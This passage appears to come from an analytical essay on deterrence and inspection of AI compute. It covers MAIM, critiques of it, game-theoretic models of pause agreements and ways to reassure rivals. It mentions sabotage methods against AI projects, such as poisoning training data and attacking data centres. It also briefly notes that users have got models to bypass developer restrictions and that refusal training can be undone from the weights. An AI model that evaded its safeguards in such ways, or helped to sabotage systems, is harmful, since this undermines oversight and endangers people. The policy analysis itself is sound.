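Finding the code in a quarter of attacks more than halves mistaken retaliation, but attacks become more common. On the model's assumption that a government would rather avoid an attack than suffer one and punish it successfully, the defender is worse off overall. Finding the code in 40% of attacks deters the attacker completely, because that risk of certain punishment exceeds its benefit. (The fall to zero would be more gradual if attackers differed in how much they stood to gain.)

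When there are several possible attackers, detecting more attacks can be harmful if it leads the defender to confuse one attacker with another. In another of the paper's examples, Iran has two potential attackers, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who is responsible. Iran at first misses a third of Israeli attacks, then learns to detect them but finds that they look like Saudi attacks. It is no longer sure enough to punish an apparent Saudi attack, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran also loses confidence in its evidence against Israel. It then punishes neither, and the probability of an attack rises from 43% to 67%.

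Baliga and colleagues prove that attacks never increase when a defender reduces false alarms, or when it detects more attacks and the new evidence identifies the right culprit. A defender that can commit in advance to how it will retaliate also suffers fewer attacks, but it should not promise harsher retaliation after every kind of evidence. If firm punishment after strong evidence deters most attacks, a larger share of the remaining weak signals will be false alarms, and retaliating after them may do more harm than good.

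The harmful effects arise because attackers know that attribution has improved. If the defender in the first example could keep its discovery of the code secret, the attacker would have no reason to behave differently, and the defender could only gain. In 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, instead publicly warned potential attackers that the United States could locate them. Such a warning is useful if attackers expect clear evidence often enough to be deterred, but if they expect it only occasionally, the warning may encourage them to gamble that the evidence against them will be ambiguous.

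## Inspection of AI compute and the threat to strike it

The drones that hit data centres in the Gulf were part of a war that had already begun. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) instead expect one great power to disable another's data centres in peacetime because of the AI system the other is building there. That attack would be preventive, and inspection might remove the reason for it if inspectors could recognise the feared programme.

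### Sabotage as a deterrent

The feared capability is superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might be able to wreck a rival's infrastructure by cyberattack, locate its nuclear submarines or shoot down its missiles. A state that built it and lost control would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers would not accept either risk and would disable a rival's project before it could succeed. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the standoff between nuclear powers.

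An attacker would probably begin with espionage. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, which developers could mistake for ordinary faults. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants, missile strikes on the same targets, and threats to assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

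Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas under MAIM the attack is the penalty and has to come before the feared capability exists. The attacker must therefore judge a project by what it might become, which requires good information. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspection, which would let them rely less on espionage. Inspectors could distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services.

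AI systems might do some of the inspecting. A verifier installed at a site would read the code and commands there and report only whether the site was creating a forbidden model. This could ease the trade-off between transparency and security, because human inspectors might learn or leak other secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea "speculative but increasingly plausible". Both sides would still need to trust the verifier, as they would a third-party inspector, and the host might tamper with it.

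Under the proposal, states would also keep their data centres vulnerable. They would build the centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and agree not to fortify them. Fewer deaths would reduce the loss from a mistaken strike, and weaker defences would increase the gain from a correct one. Both effects lower the strike threshold, so a state could justify an attack on weaker evidence.

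### What a rival could see

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the United States and China cannot watch each other well enough for deterrence to work. In its example of a false alarm, the American government sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it thinks is a race for superintelligence, when China is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. In its example of a missed threat, American spies never hear about a powerful new model design.

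Chips and data centres are fairly visible, but AI progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and ways to learn from less data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American ones. Officials from two American administrations said they were surprised. AI Frontiers adds that a breakthrough might come too fast for a rival to confirm it, that development is spread across many laboratories and sites, and that a spy sent to monitor a project could also steal from it.

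Speed could also give governments a preemptive motive to attack, in addition to the preventive one. If each government expects the other to attack it as soon as it seems close to success, each has a reason to attack before then.

Inspection would help more with false alarms than with misses. Inspectors with access to the operator's records could probably tell a cloud service with thousands of customers from one enormous training run. They would not learn about an algorithm that researchers had written elsewhere. Better algorithms also weaken any limit based on chips. If an advance cut the computing needed for a dangerous model to a quarter, a hidden cluster of 25,000 chips could do what previously took 100,000.

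In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics by defending the central forecast that capable states would probably threaten sabotage. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. The forecast could be right even if states observe each other badly, but governments would then be basing their threats on poor evidence.

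In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a defender of the original paper argues that states can watch and cripple any project that needs a vast concentration of computing power, and that they could agree to keep computing concentrated. This is a good answer for today's largest projects, but it is weaker for a future in which better algorithms have reduced the necessary scale, because a state could then gain by breaking the agreement.

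### Where the red line would lie

A state that threatens to sabotage dangerous projects has to specify which projects are dangerous. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Hendrycks's example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research.

MIRI objects that this line comes very late. Companies already want AI systems that write software on their own, and little time might pass between that acceptable use and a decisive military advantage. Developers would also approach the line gradually, and each step might seem too small to justify an attack.

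Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to automate research, creates other problems. A model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its developer intended that. Developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities, and they can extend those abilities after training. A model could therefore pass an inspection and cross the line later, without another large training run.

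Hendrycks replies, in the post that MIRI quotes, that fully automated research would probably need months to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. Other researchers think the research could go much faster. Its speed matters for inspection because, in the earlier example of monthly visits, inspectors had an 86% chance of giving timely warning if a breakout took three months, but only 33% if it took one.

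MIRI also finds the plan circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but they cannot make a convincing threat against activity they need inspections to detect. MIRI suggests that they would have to threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI. They could also threaten to attack any state that refuses inspection, since a refusal is easy to observe. But then a state that refused in order to protect military or commercial secrets would be in as much danger as one hiding a project.

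MIRI would prefer to draw the line much further from superintelligence, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors could monitor that line with much more confidence, but states would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI and forbid many projects that would have been harmless.

### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks on AI projects would be effective enough to deter them. Developers can rebuild a data centre, move training to another site or spread it across several. MIRI adds that developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the sabotage. It estimates that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, covert American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' projects but did not stop either. These few exercises used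 invented scenarios and are weak evidence, but they show that experienced players do not assume sabotage will be decisive.

Wildeford and Delaney also point out that the target could retaliate. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared in its nuclear posture review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American dominance to nuclear retaliation.

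The strike threshold shows how much these objections matter. If a mistaken attack leaves the attacker worse off by 1 and stopping a real project leaves it better off by 9, the threshold is 0.10. The table assumes that a failed attack does no harm of its own and that retaliation is equally likely whether or not the target was guilty.

| | Loss from a mistaken attack | Gain from attacking a real project | Strike threshold |
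|---|---|---|---|
| Attack always works, no retaliation | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Attack works one time in three | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Retaliation costs 3 on average | 4 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Both | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |

A government that thinks there is a 30% chance of a dangerous project attacks in the first two rows but not in the last two. So the weaknesses that critics see in MAIM as a deterrent would also protect states from mistaken attacks.

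Covert sabotage is closer to the first two rows than to the others, because the victim may not know whom to punish, or even that anyone attacked it. A government might therefore sabotage a project on evidence that would not persuade it to launch missiles. Inspection good enough to prevent a missile strike might not prevent sabotage.

The comment defending the paper replies that states could severely disrupt any current large-scale project. It adds that stealing a model is also a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. But it accepts that states have less reason to attack if they are confident that the gap will stay small. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reads the original paper as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals. He and Wildeford complain that the paper does not clearly separate this forecast from a recommendation,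 and the comment concedes that the paper could have been clearer.

### What inspectors could check by 2026

As of December 2026, no state is publicly known to have let another state's inspectors into its AI data centres to verify limits on AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a working paper from November, still treats such inspection as a proposal. Its main example is Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and later pause AI development, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

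The existing practice closest to inspecting AI compute is probably the end-use check. Officials from a country that restricts exports visit a foreign buyer to see whether it still has the goods and is using them as declared. These visits can expose chip smuggling, but they are not designed to determine what a chip has computed.

The table shows what inspectors could learn at a data centre if a state gave them access, and which methods are still only proposals.

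| Question | Method | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips does a declared site hold? | Counting, with tamper-evident cameras between visits | Possible with access; nuclear inspectors use such cameras |
| Is the site running at the declared scale? | Records of electricity and cooling | Possible with access |
| What training runs has the operator declared? | Logs and interviews | Possible with access, but the logs may be incomplete |
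| Which country is a chip in? | Measuring signal delays from known points | Proposed for treaties |
| Has a chip joined an unapproved cluster? | Firmware that limits its connections | Proposed |
| Does the code at a site obey the agreement? | An AI verifier that reports only a verdict | Speculative |
| Are there hidden clusters? | Satellite images and a register of all chips | Images exist; a complete register is proposed |
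| Have researchers found a much better algorithm? | No reliable method | Unsolved |

Even the simplest checks leave gaps. If a country had 10 million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 would be enough for a large cluster. Electricity records would show that a site was busy, but not whether its chips were serving customers or training a forbidden model.

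Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure, because a state might build underground or divide a project among ordinary-looking sites. Both may be right, depending on how much computing a dangerous project needs. A site that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide, but twenty smaller ones might not attract attention.

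There is little evidence of how well these methods work. Hendrycks and colleagues report that signal delays can locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. Some existing chips, such as Nvidia's H100, have security features that let them process data privately, and states might adapt these for verification. Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a more ambitious set of proposed hardware controls, might take several years to develop.

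A related promise, that a model will refuse dangerous requests, has proved unreliable in tests. Patell and Guest cite experiments in which users got models to do things their developers had tried to prevent. Other experiments found that anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo its training to refuse. An inspector who tested a model would therefore not know how a copy altered later would behave.

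No published test appears to have measured how often inspectors of a working data centre would miss a secret training run or wrongly report one. The detection rates in the next example are therefore assumptions.

### How good inspection would have to be

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has a secret project to build superintelligence. Its strike threshold is 0.10, as in the first row of the table on sabotage, so without inspection it would attack. Inspectors wrongly report a project in 5% of the states that have none. The table applies the earlier updating formula to 1,000 such suspects, of which 300 have a secret project.

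| Detection probability | Probability of a project after a clean report | Attacks | Mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0.30 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 275 | 35 |
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 305 | 35 |

If inspectors detect half of all projects, a clean report lowers the government's estimate from 0.30 to 0.18. That is still above the 0.10 threshold, so the government attacks every suspect anyway. The inspections therefore provide information but prevent no attacks. Inspectors would have to detect slightly more than 75% of projects for a clean report to lower the estimate to 0.10.

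Above that level, better detection prevents no more mistaken attacks. The remaining 35 follow false alarms, and only a lower false-alarm rate would reduce them. A government with such a low threshold would attack after any alarm it could not rule out.

Two weak checks together can be almost as effective as a strong one. If a chip count and an electricity audit each detected half of all projects, and their errors were independent, together they would detect 75%. They would also raise more false alarms, and the estimated probability of a project after two clean results would be 0.106, just too high. In practice, both checks would miss a cluster at a site inspectors did not know about.

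Hidden clusters therefore limit what inspection can achieve, as hidden nuclear sites do. In this case, even perfect inspection of declared sites would prevent the attack only if no more than about a quarter of secret projects were at undeclared sites.

As in the earlier models, the initial 30% might itself be lower if the rival expected effective inspection.

### An agreement with limited time

Inspection that is good enough at the start of an agreement may become too weak later. Gan studies a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI systems but continue to acquire chips. The leader is six months ahead of the follower, and each country's computing power doubles every six months.

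If the leader stopped and the follower secretly carried on, the follower would at first need 12 months to catch up, even though it is only six months behind. It would take longer than six months because the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less left to learn as it gets closer. Gan treats the leader's response window as the catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own development.

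The window shrinks during the pause because a secret project that starts later has more chips. After a year the follower has four times as much computing power and could catch up in 8.6 months. After two years it could catch up in 5.7 months, although neither country's AI has improved.

Gan combines this window with a game in which each country chooses whether to pause or advance. The table shows one country's payoffs before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

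| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both get 1.0 instead of 2.5. With monitoring, evidence of a secret project arrives at random at an average rate of *m* findings per month, and each country pays 27*m*. The chance of at least one finding within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If the other country learns of the project in time, it resumes its own development and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A country therefore complies if

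2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − e^(−*mw*)),

which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383.

Each country will also refuse to pay so much for monitoring that the pause becomes worse than a race. So 2.5 − 27*m* must be at least 1.0, which limits *m* to about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that neither country would pay for enough monitoring to deter the follower.

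| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Cooperation possible until month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Restarting development takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 | Never |

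Verified safety research extends the agreement because it makes a catastrophe less likely while both countries comply, which gives each of them more to lose by cheating. The figure of 31.8 months for cheaper monitoring, unlike the others, marks when Gan's game stops applying rather than when cooperation fails. By then the follower no longer has time to catch up before the pause is due to end at 36 months.

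The last row shows a problem for countries that are nearly equal. A follower that did all of its own research with as many chips as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. That is too short for an agreement to start at the original monitoring cost, though one could start at half that cost.

Gan chose the inputs behind these dates for illustration and writes that no evidence guides the values the game assigns to survival and strategic control. The game also uses lower risks than the scenario behind the rest of the model, in which racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. With the scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to resume development would not be believable. Cooperation would then be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The finding that the window shrinks as chips accumulate is much more robust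 than any of the dates.

### If a country could answer with an attack

Neither country in Gan's game can attack. A country that discovers a secret project can either resume its own development or keep waiting. The game therefore shows when two rivals might maintain a pause, but not when one would strike the other's data centres.

If discovery instead led to an attack that left the cheater with a payoff of 0, and nothing else in the game changed, less monitoring would be enough to deter cheating. The catch-up time needed would fall from 6.89 to 4.44 months, and cooperation could last until about month 30.6.

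Several conditions and risks make that extra year less attractive. The threat works only if the victim does better by attacking than by resuming development, which has a payoff of 1.0 for the victim. Gan also assumes that every finding is true. In the original game a false finding would end the countries' pause, but here it would start a war. A country that could attack might also prefer to do so before any agreement began.

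Gan's conditions for deterrence also leave much more doubt than an attacker with a low threshold could tolerate. At the start of the pause, monitoring has only a 32% chance of revealing a secret project in time, which is enough to deter a country with the payoffs in the table. But a government that thought there was a 30% chance that its rival was cheating would still put the chance at 23% after monitoring found nothing, well above a threshold of 10%. It would need another reason for confidence, such as knowing that its rival's payoffs were those in the table.

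### Inspecting machines and judging intentions

Sometimes states are sure of a rival's capability but unsure of its intentions. Patell and Guest consider a case in which the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to give it a lasting advantage over every other country, and its rivals do not know whether it would use that advantage to destroy their independence.

In their game, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It first sends a signal about its intentions. Its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side *c*. If there is no war, the leading state gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it, which would cost the rival *V*, an amount larger than *c*. If the rival learns nothing from the signal and thinks the leading state is aggressive with probability *a*, waiting costs it *aV* on average. War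 is better for it when

*a* > *c*/*V*.

If *c* is 1 and *V* is 10, this threshold is 0.10, the same as in the inspection example, but the probability now concerns a hidden intention rather than a hidden project.

Inspectors could count every chip and test every model without learning much about a state's intentions. A state may behave well today because other states can still punish it, and an advantage in AI would remove that constraint. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a state's aims change because elections bring in a new government or because its leaders, as they may, want more once they can get it. Even if an inspection could establish a government's present aims, it would not show what the next government would do.

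Making sacrifices to prove good intentions does not solve the problem in the game. An aggressive state has at least as much reason as a restrained one to avoid a preventive war, because it also hopes to exploit its advantage later. It would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained state would make, and its rival could not tell which kind of state it faced.

A large enough penalty for exploiting the advantage can deter even an aggressive state. Suppose such a state would gain 50 by exploiting its advantage. With a penalty of 10, it would promise restraint, wait until it was strong enough and then break its promise for a net gain of 40. With a penalty above 50, it would keep its promise. Its rival could then safely leave it alone without knowing its intentions.

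Patell and Guest suggest that the United States might create such a penalty by keeping many of its AI chips in another country. The United States could use them remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Inspectors could check that the chips were there and that the United States had not built replacements at home. But the gains from dominance might exceed the value of any chips a government would agree to send abroad, and a state with overwhelming power might take them back.

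Technical limits on the AI itself would reduce how much rivals had to take on trust. A state might build only systems that could not help it attack other countries, or that would refuse to. Its rivals would then need to verify that the known systems had these limits and that there were no powerful unknown ones. They would also have to worry that a system which refused to design weapons might help build a later one that did not refuse, or make a scientific discovery that the military could use without any AI.

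Patell and Guest think reassurance would be easier if rivals doubted that the United States would ever gain a decisive advantage, or expected any advantage to be temporary. Their games include neither this uncertainty nor inspectors. If the rival thinks the advantage will arrive with probability *s*, its expected loss from waiting becomes *saV*. With *c* and *V* as before and *a* at 0.3, war is better for the rival only if *s* is above one third.

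Inspection of present capability can therefore matter even when intentions remain hidden, but its effect depends on what inspectors find. Lowering *s* from 0.5 to 0.2, by showing that the leading state was far from a decisive advantage, would remove its rival's reason to attack, while raising *s* from 0.2 to 0.5 would create one. Patell and Guest see a similar danger in some gestures of restraint. If the Pentagon relaxed its secrecy rules for weapons designed with AI, it might reassure other governments about how it would use them but also reveal that such weapons were coming.
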